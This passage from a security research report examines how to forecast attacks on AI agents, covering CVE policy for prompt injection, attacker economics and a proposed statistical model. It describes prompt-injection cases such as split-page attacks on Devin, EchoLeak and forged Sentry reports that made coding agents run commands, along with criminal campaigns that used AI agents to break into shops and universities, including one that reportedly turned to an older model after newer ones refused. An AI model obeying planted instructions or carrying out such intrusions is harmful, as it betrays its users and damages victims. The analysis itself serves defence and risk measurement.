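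An attacker can also split the instructions across web pages. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, one page got the coding agent Devin to start a local server and visit a second page, which contained instructions to open the server to the internet. A signature for either page might detect only half of an attack, or flag a harmless tutorial. Other injections take effect only when a condition is met, such as a user asking to pay an invoice, so a test that doesn't meet the condition misses them.

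### Which flaws get a CVE

For years, most flaws in hosted services had no public entry. A 2019 rule allowed CVEs for cloud flaws that customers or other companies had to act on, as Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains. The current rules, whose basic form dates from 2024, recommend an identifier if a flaw could cause significant harm *or* if others need to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) cites that "or" as encouragement to assign CVEs to serious flaws that customers can do nothing about, and announces that Microsoft will do so for critical ones. Microsoft also added a filter so customers can hide these entries. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

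By contrast, OpenAI's November 2025 policy is to assign CVEs for flaws in software it distributes but generally not for "server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). The policy does not cover jailbreaks and other ways around a model's rules. A flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would probably get no CVE from OpenAI, even though the harm could be the same. The CVE Program has a remedy when a vendor declines to assign a CVE, but only if the flaw is public. A higher body in the programme must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have someone else assign the identifier within 72 hours.

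Callahan reports that Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority for its own software and services on 28 July 2026. So the largest AI companies now make the first decision about whether their own flaws enter the CVE list, and comparing vendors by number of CVEs would partly measure their disclosure policies.

The rules also exclude much of what makes prompt injection hard to stop. Under them, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. A new wording that gets past an injection filter therefore normally gets no CVE. EchoLeak got past such a filter, but its CVE is for disclosing data. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* reports that the programme's AI working group, formed in August 2024, drew a similar distinction early on.

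AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists a Claude Code flaw that does fit a vulnerability record. A gap in the program's sandbox let commands write outside the folder they should have been confined to. To exploit the gap reliably, an attacker needed a prompt injection to start the command. The sandbox flaw has a CVE and was fixed in version 2.1.64, but the model's susceptibility to the injection has no CVE or fixed version.

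The working group has been trying to write this down for some time. The CVE Board (2025) minutes from January mention a draft position on AI flaws, and in October the Board discussed a draft playbook on when prompt injection should get an identifier.

Even a flaw that qualifies for a CVE may get one late. The Context7 flaw became public on 5 March 2026, but its CVE came out on 18 August, according to GCVE's page on prompt-injection weaknesses. EPSS couldn't have scored the flaw during those five months, though attackers could already read about it.

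### What other records count

Many CVE entries cite a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of mistake. Since 2024 the CWE has included a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427. GCVE listed 19 CVEs of this type in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 by early December, but both numbers are poor counts of agent flaws. Under the guidance for CWE-1427, indirect injection may belong to a different type, and EchoLeak's entry does not cite CWE-1427. The 32 also include a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i that has no apparent connection to a language model. A forecaster who wants a full list has to read the descriptions. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort the CVE entries from 2021 to 2025.

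Other projects start from AI rather than from software flaws. According to Zafran, MITRE ATLAS maps the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, the security foundation OWASP publishes a list of the top ten risks for language models, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies failures by stage of development. OWASP is also developing a scoring scheme, AIVSS, which adjusts a CVSS score for properties such as an agent's autonomy. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near misses. GCVE lets users attach "sightings" to a vulnerability, including reports that they did or did not see it exploited.

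| Record | What one entry is | Whether it records exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A type of mistake | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique | In some case studies, alongside research demonstrations |
| OWASP top ten | A category of risk | No |
| OWASP's AIVSS | A severity score for one flaw | No |
| AVID | A failure of an AI system | Not as a regular record of attacks |
| AI Incident Database | An event that caused or nearly caused harm | Yes, if someone reported it publicly |
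| GCVE sightings | One user's observation of one vulnerability | Yes, including "not exploited" |

A forecasting model could take features from ATLAS and the OWASP list, which describe how an attack works and what it needs, but their entries are too broad to serve as labels. "Indirect prompt injection" is a single technique that somebody uses every month, so a forecast for that entry would always be close to 100%.

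The incident database records real outcomes, including some with no CVE. But it contains only events that somebody noticed and omits agents that read planted text and ignored it, so it can't be used to calculate how often injection succeeds. The sightings come closest to the data needed for a forecast, partly because they include reports of no exploitation, which are rare elsewhere. However, they depend on volunteers, and each one must be linked to a vulnerability that has an identifier.

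### How far better CVE records would help

Some people think the CVE system needs better entries rather than a replacement. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* draws an analogy with SQL injection, where the flaw is in the application that passes on an unsafe query, not in the database that runs it. NVIDIA argues that a model that follows a hostile prompt is likewise working as designed, and that the application around it should have limited what the prompt could do. It makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training. NVIDIA releases its own models, so it has an interest in where the blame goes. The CVE working group also thinks that most problems arise in applications.

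This view fits much of the evidence. EchoLeak depended on a way to get data out of Copilot, and ordinary software can block such a route however the model behaves. The Claude Code sandbox gap is also a fixable flaw in code. If vendors gave every flaw of this kind its own CVE, forecasters would have a much better list of the places where an injection can do damage.

Several gaps would close without a new system. If OpenAI assigned CVE numbers to serious server-side flaws, as Microsoft does, whether a flaw was listed would depend less on which company had it. If every record gave dates and models, as Amazon's does for Kiro Web, a forecaster could tell who had been exposed and when. Amazon's record lacks the hosted-service tag, which the rules appear to require, so a search for that tag would miss it. Consistent weakness types would make agent flaws easy to find. Participants in a CVE Program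 pilot already have guidance to consider likely exposure and real-world configurations, and records could include their conclusions.

A forecast of what attackers will do has to include weaknesses common to all models, because attackers can exploit them as easily as rare ones. NVIDIA's argument that a CVE adds nothing for a common weakness is reasonable for a list of things to fix, but not for a forecast. The CVE rules also advise against CVEs for products that were never publicly available, so an agent that a bank builds for its own staff will stay off the list even if the records improve.

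Better entries also wouldn't show whether anyone had exploited a flaw, because the CVE Program doesn't require records to include that information. CISA adds its own assessment, but it marked exploitation of the Kiro Web flaw as "none" 80 minutes after publication, which was probably too little time to learn what had happened since May. Amazon may have logs that would show whether anyone exploited the flaw, but the CVE rules don't require it to search them or publish what it finds.

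## What attacks on agents cost and what they pay

A planted instruction costs almost nothing to write, yet Nakibly and Babo found only 43 attacks in about 142.7 million GitHub items. The cost of writing one is a small part of an attacker's calculation, because most injections earn nothing. For attackers who want money, a simple profit formula helps explain why they leave most vulnerabilities alone and why defenders can partly predict which ones they use. The formula also shows where agents differ from ordinary software.

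### The attacker's profit

expected profit = N × p × V − F − N × c − E

*N* is the number of targets the attack reaches, either servers that receive a malicious request or agents that read a planted instruction. *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds against a given target, and *V* is the money the attacker makes from each success. *F* is the fixed cost, such as buying an exploit, which doesn't depend on *N*. *c* is the cost of each additional target. *E* is the expected penalty, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow.

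In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a shorter formula: profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. They point out that some attackers act out of curiosity or ideology, or for a government. These attackers may attack at a loss, so neither formula applies to them.

All the numbers in this example are invented.

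| | Conventional exploit | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reached (N) | 5,000 servers | 250 agents |
| Chance of success (p) | 4% | 0.4% |
| Value per success (V) | $150 | $150 |
| Income (N × p × V) | $30,000 | $150 |
| Fixed cost (F) | $6,000 | $200 |
| Cost of all targets (N × c) | $500 | $100 |
| Expected penalty (E) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected profit | $21,500 | −$2,150 |

An attacker posts 5,000 texts containing the injection at two cents each, but agents read only 250 of them. An agent that reads one obeys it 2% of the time, and one in five agents that obey can reach something worth stealing, so each text read has a 0.4% chance of success.

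Making the text free to write and post would only reduce the loss to $1,850. The result depends mainly on the chance of success times the value of a success. If the agents held credentials worth $5,000 instead of $150, the same attack would have an expected profit of $2,700. It would still be a gamble, because the attacker can expect only one success on average and has a 37% chance of none (0.996^250).

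For the conventional exploit, the number of targets matters most. With 1,000 servers instead of 5,000, it would lose $2,100. Rearranging the formula shows why:

expected profit = N × (p × V − c) − F − E

The part in brackets is the margin on each target, $5.90 for the exploit and $0.20 for the injection. To cover its fixed cost and penalty, the exploit must reach about 1,360 servers, and the injection must reach 11,000 agents. If one agent reads the injection for every 20 texts posted, the attacker must post 220,000 texts, and a campaign that large would be easy to notice.

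### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most users never experience most attacks. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains this by separating scalable attacks, whose cost grows slowly as the attacker adds targets, from non-scalable ones, which need new work for every victim. Security advice often assumes instead that the attacker knows all of a user's defences and goes for the weakest, in which case anyone with a single gap should expect a break-in.

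*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name would open an occasional account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth. Suppose each name costs $2 to find and one in 5,000 opens an account with $1,000 in it. The attacker then takes in an average of 20 cents per target and loses $1.80, so attacking more people increases the loss.

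An attack on rarely used software may make money on each target, but there are too few targets to cover the fixed cost of developing the exploit. Carlini and colleagues compare an application with 10,000 users to one with 10 million. An exploit for the smaller one is probably much cheaper, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals attack the popular product even though it has better defences.

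Some attacks on agents scale to many targets, while others must be tailored to each one. Some of the GitHub attackers first read the target project's configuration, which is worth the effort only if the project has something valuable. An attacker can copy one sentence onto a thousand web pages, but it works only on agents that follow generic instructions.

### What exploits cost on a criminal market

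Some fixed costs have a market price. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) covers 89 exploits advertised from July 2010 to April 2017 on a Russian cybercrime forum, which Allodi calls RuMarket to protect his anonymity. The exploits targeted 57 vulnerabilities in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle products. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to get into the forum.

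Most exploits sold for between $150 and $8,000, though a few old ones sold for less. The median price of a package that buyers could adapt to their own attacks was $3,000. The median price to rent an exploit kit, a web server that tries several exploits on each visitor, was $400 for a period of weeks. The kit's owner spreads the fixed cost over many customers, so someone with a few hundred dollars can run an attack they could not have developed themselves.

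Exploit prices fell with age, faster for some products than for others. In Allodi's regression, Oracle exploits, all for Java, lost about 61% of their price each time their age doubled, while Microsoft exploits lost only about 5%. Browser makers had started blocking Java plug-ins, which removed most of the targets at once, but many Windows and Office users were slow to update.

Vulnerabilities whose exploits are sold on the market are also more likely to be attacked. Symantec, a maker of antivirus software, had recorded attacks for 66 (85%) of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, while the EPSS sensors had recorded attacks for only 6.4% of all CVEs by the end of 2022. The sensors differ, but not enough to explain a gap that large. Among the 78, a package at twice the price had roughly half the odds of recorded attacks, and packages that drew more discussion had higher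 odds.

CVSS seems to predict attacks better here than it did in the EPSS tests. Symantec had recorded attacks for 93% of the traded exploits whose flaws scored 9 or more, and for 62% of the rest. A severity score can't identify the few flaws that attackers will exploit, but it seems to help predict which of those they will use most.

Allodi does not claim that low prices cause attacks, and a seller might well cut the price of an exploit that everyone already has. The data cover one forum and mass attacks on ordinary computers, mostly running Windows, and exclude spies and zero-days. They are about ten years old, so the dollar figures are out of date, though the connection between an exploit's cost and its use has probably changed less.

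An exploit seller has to tell buyers what they are paying for without revealing how the exploit works, since a buyer who knows that no longer needs to pay. Sellers on RuMarket did this by quoting CVE identifiers. In a sample of advertisements, 30 of the 35 exploits had one, and buyers asked for the identifier if it was missing. So attackers used the same list as defenders to decide which exploits were worth buying.

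### Why attackers keep using the same flaws

Once an attacker has paid for an exploit, its fixed cost no longer affects whether to keep using it. In the invented example, suppose patching gradually lowers the old exploit's success rate from 4%. A new exploit for the same servers would restore the 4% but cost another $6,000. Each percentage point of success is worth $7,500 (1% of 5,000 servers at $150 each), so buying the new exploit is profitable only once the old one's rate has dropped by 0.8 points, to 3.2%. If the new one costs $20,000, the attacker should wait until the rate is down to about 1.3%.

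RuMarket fits this pattern. A new exploit for the same vendor's software typically appeared about six months after the previous one, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 401 days, even though researchers were constantly publishing severe flaws in those products. Allodi's explanation is that most of these flaws were of no economic interest to attackers, because an attacker who can already break into a million unpatched computers can reach few more with another flaw in the same program.

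As a result, attackers concentrate on a small number of flaws and stay with them. EPSS depends on this pattern, because its features would not help if attackers picked flaws at random each month. Several of those features can be read as estimates of terms in the formula. A vendor's name is a rough guide to the number of targets, public exploit code lowers the fixed cost, and words such as "remote" and "code execution" suggest a higher chance of success and a more valuable result. Recent attacks are an even stronger signal because they show that somebody has already paid the fixed cost.

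### What changes when the target is an agent

A server exploit may take weeks of skilled work, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection. Injection attempts are therefore more frequent, and their exact wording is harder to predict because changing it takes almost no effort. The method changes less than the wording. Hofer and colleagues found that injections meant to work for any user request did at least as well as those tuned to one known request, so an attacker doesn't have to know what the victim will ask the agent to do. Better language models wrote more effective injections, though some models with safety training refused to write them.

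Attackers also lose little when an attack on an agent fails. An agent that ignores a planted instruction usually raises no alarm, and the text stays in place for the next agent to read. A failed attack on a server, by contrast, can set off an alarm, and if it used a zero-day, it can reveal the flaw to defenders. Attackers who target agents have little reason to wait for good odds, so there should be more attempts, and their number should be fairly easy to forecast from past numbers. But each attempt is then weaker evidence that anyone will suffer harm.

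An attacker can often test a server exploit on a copy of the software until it works reliably, but testing a prompt injection gives only a success rate. This uncertainty deters attackers who need a particular victim or have only one chance, so it should make serious attacks less frequent. It also makes the behaviour of a single agent harder to predict. The total number of successful attacks across thousands of agents may be easier to predict, provided that the agents don't all run the same model. If they do, an injection that works on one may work on most of them.

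A change by one vendor can end a technique everywhere. Microsoft, for example, closed EchoLeak for every customer by fixing its own servers. When owners patch their servers one at a time, an exploit's income declines more slowly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technique earns $1,000 a month. If the vendor has a one in 20 chance of stopping it each month, the attacker can expect to earn $20,000 in total. If the chance is one in four, the expected total is only $4,000. When a technique is likely to be stopped sooner, attackers have less reason to spend money on development and more reason to immediately use whatever they have.

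John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group told Help Net Security (2026), in *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, that criminals often use zero-days in fast mass campaigns, because victims learn that something has happened when they are extorted and the flaw doesn't stay secret for long. If attacks on agents also came in short bursts, they would be less frequent over a year and much harder to predict. The attack record from before a vendor's change would also be of little use for predicting attacks in the months after it.

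The value of a successful attack depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on tests by Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents. Developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their programs, and some have a coding agent read the reports and fix the errors. Tenet found that an outsider could submit a false report containing instructions, which the agent then carried out with the developer's full privileges. At least 2,388 organisations were exposed. Tenet confirmed the problem on more than 100 real targets and puts the success rate at 85% across the most popular agents.

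An 85% success rate greatly changes the result for the invented injection. Suppose the attacker sends a report to all 2,388 organisations and an agent reads it in one out of 20. About 119 agents read it and 101 obey. At $150 for each agent that obeys, and with the other costs as in the table, the expected profit is about $13,000. The 85% comes from tests rather than real crimes, and Tenet has a commercial interest in a high figure. Still, the example shows how easily an injection becomes profitable when the text arrives through a channel that the agent trusts. The technique is also fragile, since one change at Sentry might remove every target.

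Because agents have different permissions, attackers target those with shell access or valuable credentials more often than others. These differences also make victims easier to predict, since an outsider can often see what an agent is allowed to do. The many GitHub attacks on large technology companies fit this pattern.

Finally, the attacker has to turn access into money. An agent that forwards its user's calendar to an attacker has been fully compromised, but probably no one would pay for the calendar. This extra step makes attacks less frequent and more predictable, because attackers prefer things that already have buyers, such as payment cards, passwords and cryptocurrency. Underhill reports that criminals are developing tools for injections, so a market for injections themselves may eventually form. But sellers would have no CVE identifier to cite, and an injection that works on the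 day of the sale may fail after the next model update.

### When the attacker has agents too

Attackers also use AI agents as tools, mostly against ordinary websites and servers. The victim may not use AI at all. Using agents this way changes the costs of conventional exploitation, which is separate from prompt injection.

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues predicted that language models would lower the fixed cost of finding flaws, making it worthwhile to look for them in software with few users. They also predicted that each successful attack would be worth more, because a model can read everything on a stolen computer and work out what that victim would pay for. Before language models, attackers could rarely both target many victims and study each one closely.

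They tested the second prediction on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the conventional tool cost $1.50, so the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The model also found an executive's affair with a colleague, which an attacker could use for blackmail. A search for password patterns would not find this.

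The paper's judgement that models were worse than experts at finding vulnerabilities is out of date, and criminals have since run the experiment on a much larger scale. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructs one campaign from the attacker's server, which the security company Gambit recovered. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes another. Both operators wrote in Chinese, attacked online shops and used Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates several AI agents. They may be the same person or group.

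| | Sela | Claims Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 to 15 September 2026 | From 25 September to mid-October 2026 |
| Targets | 105 | More than 1,200 |
| Compromised | At least 27 | More than 100 |
| Share compromised | About 26% | About 8% |
| Model costs per target | About $25 | About $4 |
| Model costs per success | About $100 | About $50 |

The $25 in Sela's title is the cost of attacking a company, whether or not the attack succeeds. It comes from the operator's review of 101 scans, which cost from $3.13 to $79.31 each, so combining it with the 105 attacks gives only a rough cost per success. Sela also counts a company as compromised if the attacker got any meaningful access. None of the figures include the operator's time, but the operator spent little. In the campaign Reuters describes, the instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents typically worked for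 about 23 hours before they got in.

Income is much harder to establish. In Sela's case, the agents took at least 600,000 payment card records, all from two companies. The operator had probably spent $12,000 to $18,000 on models since late July, so two or three cents per card would have covered that. The other 25 or more companies mattered far less. An attacker who can't tell in advance which companies will be profitable has a good reason to attack many of them.

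Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), the investigation behind the Reuters story, shows how the attackers chose their targets. A typical task named shops in four countries with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, where an automated browser had checked that customers could place orders. The agents had made breaking in cheap, but Fagerland thinks the attackers wanted lasting access that they could turn into money later. Reuters couldn't establish how much data they had taken.

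AI model vendors can push the costs back up. According to Sela, the operator used Claude Opus 4.6 to direct the campaign because newer Anthropic models had refused. But a cheap DeepSeek model was good enough for the attacks themselves.

### Eleven minutes, after a day of failure

Amazon reported the clearest case of agents finding a new flaw. On 10 September its researchers found a Cairn server with no password that held the full history of an attack on universities in East Asia. The operator, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, had given the agents a list of addresses and told them to get control of a server.

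*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign that mostly failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database. On another server they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. The third target ran MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The agents mapped the application and found an upload feature that let them write files outside the intended folder. About 11 minutes after they started mapping, they were writing files on the server.

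Amazon is highly confident that nobody had reported the flaw before. It had no CVE, so EPSS could not have scored it. CISA did not list it until 23 November, eleven weeks after the campaign began.

Eleven minutes understates what the flaw cost to find, because the campaign ran for about 48 hours and the failed attempts count too. Even so, two days of computing is very little for a zero-day. A human criminal would probably not have studied a medical imaging tool for the sake of a few installations, and this used to protect unpopular software. In this case nobody had to decide that MONAI Label was worth the effort, because the operator chose the universities and the agents looked for flaws in whatever was running there.

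### Does the past still predict the future?

If agents can find a new way in for a few dollars, past exploitation might become a poor guide to future exploitation. In the earlier calculation, when a new exploit cost $6,000, the attacker kept the old one until its success rate had dropped by 0.8 percentage points. At $50, he should switch after a drop of 0.007 points, which is almost at once. Attackers would then have no reason to stay with old flaws, and EPSS would have no concentration of exploitation to learn from. Sela reports that the agents chose each path as they went and used mostly different methods on different victims.

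The main reply is that AI also makes old exploits cheaper to use. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that Cairn's agents tried Log4Shell at one of the universities nearly five years after that flaw became public. The attempt failed, but an agent can try a hundred old flaws before it looks for a new one. EPSS counts failed attempts, so old flaws will keep showing exploitation activity if its sensors detect these attempts. Reusing an exploit also costs less than getting even a cheap new one, and the attacker reused the MONAI Label flaw to break into a second university as soon as he had it.

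Timing data also suggest that history remains useful, though they are mixed. On RuMarket, half of the new stand-alone exploits went on sale within 75 days of the flaw's disclosure, and sellers were getting about 30% faster each year. If that trend had continued, the delay would now be a few days. Attackers use some flaws even sooner, and they exploited the Langflow flaw within a day. But the median addition to VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026 came 80 days after the flaw's publication. (The 75-day and 80-day figures aren't comparable, because Allodi recorded advertisements and VulnCheck records evidence of attacks.) A forecaster seems to have weeks to collect signals for at least half of the flaws that attackers eventually use.

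The types of flaw have changed less than the ways of finding them. In one attack that Sela documents, the agents injected a database command through a login form, read one-time passwords that the site had stored in plain text, and uploaded a program where the site expected an image. Criminals used all three techniques long before language models existed. Forecasts based on types of weakness could therefore still work when those based on particular CVEs do not.

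The reply also doesn't address the fact that EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE. The login form and upload page in that attack apparently belonged to the shop's own website, and a flaw in one company's website normally gets no CVE. EPSS could keep predicting correctly which published flaws attackers will use while more and more break-ins happen through unpublished ones, and its calibration plot wouldn't show the change. Detecting it would require measuring each year what share of break-ins start with a known CVE. The histories from open Cairn servers contain much of the necessary information, at least for careless attackers.

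The argument about falling costs matters little for prompt injection, because writing a new injection has always been nearly free. Attackers don't need to reuse an old injection to recover an investment, but they copy the same few templates anyway. Earlier targets are probably a better guide to the next attack, because a project such as Google's Gemini CLI, which has already been attacked several times, is presumably still as attractive as before.

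## Designing a forecast for agent flaws

Nobody appears to have published a model that predicts which flaws in AI agents attackers will use. The closest work estimates other things. For example, *SkillSecurer* (2026) looks for weaknesses in skills, which are packages of instructions that give an agent a new ability. It attacked five skills inside a container and counted an attack only if its effect could be verified independently. These tests show which weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but they don't predict whether anyone will exploit them.

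Two other works rate attacks without learning from attack records. When a threat to a language model has no CVE, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) borrows the CVSS ratings for ease of attack from a CVE with similar preconditions. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) had three language models rate 56 attacks and averaged their ratings.

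The unit, event and stages described below are therefore an untested proposal. The attack counts and success rates come from published studies, and invented numbers are marked as such.

### The unit, the event and the window

EPSS forecasts one CVE at a time. For prompt injection, the proposed unit combines a type of agent, the channel through which outside text reaches it, and the attacker's aim. One example is the theft of credentials from agents that sort new issues on public GitHub projects. Forecasting a single injection text would be too narrow because an attacker can reword it in seconds, while forecasting prompt injection as a whole would be too broad because somebody attempts it every month.

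Nakibly and Babo list the date, target and goal of each of their 43 attacks, so it is possible to count them this way.

| Agent that the text addressed | Steal secrets | Use the agent for a side job | Forge the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts new issues | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Runs automated builds and tests | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews code | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Any agent that reads the item | 3 | 16 | 0 |

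The attacker's aim depends heavily on the agent. All eight attempts to forge a verdict targeted agents that sort issues, so a model that treated agent and aim as independent would get most of these cells wrong. Apart from the 16 side jobs, eleven of which came from one account, even the fullest cells contain few cases. Splitting the units further, for example by vendor, would leave most cells empty.

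The event being forecast is an attempt, in which someone other than the agent's owner puts instructions in the channel for the agent to act against its owner or user. As in EPSS, an attempt counts even if it fails. Tests that can't do harm and are labeled as tests don't count. This rule removed 11 items from the GitHub study.

The forecast window is 30 days, the same as that of EPSS, so that an organisation can use the two together. A longer window would contain more attacks, but the agent's model would be more likely to change before the window ended.

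An outside group can record attempts in public channels. Nakibly and Babo have released their detection tool, whose first filter handles about 4,300 items a second on a laptop-class machine, or all 142.7 million in around nine hours. Only the companies that run the agents can count attempts in email and private documents. They could report monthly totals of texts read, attempts found and attempts obeyed without sharing the texts, and a neutral body such as FIRST could combine the totals.

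### Attempts, compliance and harm

A forecast of attempts is not yet a forecast of harm. The proposal estimates each stage separately and multiplies:

expected harmful events = n × λ × r × c × h

Here *n* is the number of items that arrive in the channel during the window, and λ is the rate of attempts per item. *r* is the chance that the agent reads an attempt, *c* is the chance that it complies with one it has read, and *h* is the chance that compliance causes harm.

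The stages need separate estimates because different people can measure them and they change at different speeds. A vendor can change *c* overnight by replacing the model, while λ depends on what attackers want. Laboratory success is also weak evidence about λ, since the success rate in *FORGE* hardly varied with the EPSS score.

The probabilities must describe the same agents, because multiplying overall averages can give badly wrong answers. Suppose one project receives ten attempts a month and its agent obeys 2% of them, while another receives one attempt a month and its agent obeys 40%. The expected number of obeyed attempts is 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6 a month. Multiplying the total of 11 attempts by the average compliance rate of 21% gives 2.3, nearly four times the correct figure.

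### Which EPSS features carry over

EPSS can use its existing features for conventional flaws in agent software, but instruction-following flaws require substitutes for most of the ten feature families that Jacobs and colleagues describe.

| EPSS feature family | Status | Candidate for agent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | Needs a substitute | Reusable attack templates that work on several models |
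| Public lists such as KEV | Needs a substitute | Earlier attempts against the same agent |
| Social media | Carries over | Posts that name the product or the technique |
| Scanning tools | Needs a substitute | Public test suites that include the attack |
| References | No equivalent | Most injections have no public record that could collect references |
| Description keywords | Needs a substitute | The agent's tools and permissions |
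| CVSS metrics | Needs a substitute | Who can write to the channel, and whether a person approves the agent's actions |
| Weakness type | Needs a substitute | The channel and the attacker's aim |
| Vendor | Carries over | The vendor's name, plus the number of deployments if known |
| Age | Needs a substitute | Days since the agent's model or instructions last changed |

Who can write to the channel is probably the most useful of these. Accounts with no connection to the project posted 29 of the 43 GitHub attacks, and they could do so only because anyone may open an issue. An agent that reads only its own team's notes should get a much lower estimate.

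Popularity is a limited guide to which repositories will be attacked. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed in November, six had more than 10,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and 12 had fewer than ten. Deployment counts would be a better measure, but vendors rarely publish them.

A template is the closest thing to published exploit code, since it saves the next attacker work. But most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found weren't attacks on an agent's user, so a forecaster should record the instructions in each template as well as how often it appears.

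The measured rate at which an agent obeys planted instructions is one candidate with no counterpart in EPSS. It belongs in the compliance stage. It might also affect attempts if attackers learn which agents are weak, but there is no evidence of that yet.

The data can't support all these features at once. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten positive cases per feature. If we merge GitHub attacks with the same date, repository and goal, and count the eleven copied issues once, 28 campaigns remain. That is enough for two or three features, whereas EPSS version 3 uses 1,477.

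### Learning from few attacks

A gamma-Poisson model is a standard way to estimate a rate from a small count. Suppose a recorder finds *k* attacks in *n* million items, and the true rate is λ attacks per million. The Poisson part assumes that attacks arrive independently, so *k* varies around λn. The gamma part describes what the forecaster believed about λ beforehand, using two numbers, *a* and *b*. Roughly, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen *a* attacks in *b* million items. After the count, the estimate is:

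λ ~ Gamma(a + k, b + n), with mean (a + k) / (b + n)

For GitHub as a whole, the count of 43 attacks is large enough that the starting belief hardly affects the estimate. Dividing by 142.7 million items gives a rate of 0.30 attacks per million. With a very weak starting belief (*a* = 1 and *b* close to 0), the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.41.

That interval is too narrow because the attacks weren't independent. Using the 28 campaigns instead gives 0.20 campaigns per million, with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.28.

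The average is also useless for a project whose agent is a known target. Google's Gemini CLI received four attacks while its numbering of issues and pull requests advanced by about 7,300. At 0.30 per million, the expected number was 0.002. (Two of the four have the same date and consecutive issue numbers, so they may be one person's work.)

More data of the same kind won't fix this. If the forecaster bases the starting belief on all of GitHub, with *a* = 43 and *b* = 142.7, Gemini CLI's own record raises the estimate only to 0.33 per million. Setting *b* this high assumes that all projects have nearly the same rate. The value of *b* should instead reflect how much the rates of similar projects differ.

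As an invented example, suppose prominent projects with a public issue-sorting agent average 100 attacks per million items, and we give this estimate as much weight as 5,000 observed items. Then *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.005.

| Project | Attacks counted | Items | Estimated attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New project with no record | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Established project, never attacked | 0 | 7,300 | 41 |
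| Gemini CLI | 3 | 7,300 | 285 |

(The last row leaves out Gemini CLI's first attack, because the period starts with it. The estimate is still somewhat high because the period also ends with an attack.)

The chance of at least one attack among the next *m* million items is:

1 − [(b + n) / (b + n + m)]^(a + k)

Gemini CLI gets about 1,300 new items in 30 days, so its chance of an attack is about 30%. Using the GitHub average would have given an estimate of 0.04%.

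The invented belief affects some projects' estimates more than others. If the group's average were 10 per million instead of 100, Gemini CLI's estimate would fall only from 285 to 248, but the never-attacked project's would fall from 41 to 4. Estimating *a* and *b* properly requires attack counts for many comparable projects, including those with no attacks, and nobody has collected those counts.

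The next step is to estimate how often each model obeys an attack. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed seven of the 17 attacks aimed at issue-sorting agents but only one of the other 26, or 19% overall. The other four models obeyed none. For the attacks on issue-sorting agents, adding half a success and half a failure to each model's count keeps any estimate from being exactly zero, and gives 42% for Luna and 2.8% for each of the others.

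Now take a project that is attacked as often as Gemini CLI and assume that its agent reads 90% of the attempts.

| | With GPT-5.6 Luna | With one of the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts in 30 days | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Chance that the agent reads an attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that it complies | 42% | 2.8% |
| Chance that complying exposes data or runs an outsider's commands | 43% | 43% |
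| Expected serious events in 30 days | 0.06 | 0.004 |

The 43% comes from only three of Luna's seven failures, and the replay used simulated tools, so the bottom row illustrates the method more than the real risk. Still, with the same forecast of attempts, changing the model reduces the estimate by a factor of 15.

The upper limit on an attack's success rate gets tighter as failed attempts accumulate. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which people tried to get an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to leak a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed, which puts the limit at 0.05% if the attempts were independent. If each participant mostly repeated one idea, the effective number of attempts is closer to 2,000 and the limit is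 0.15%.

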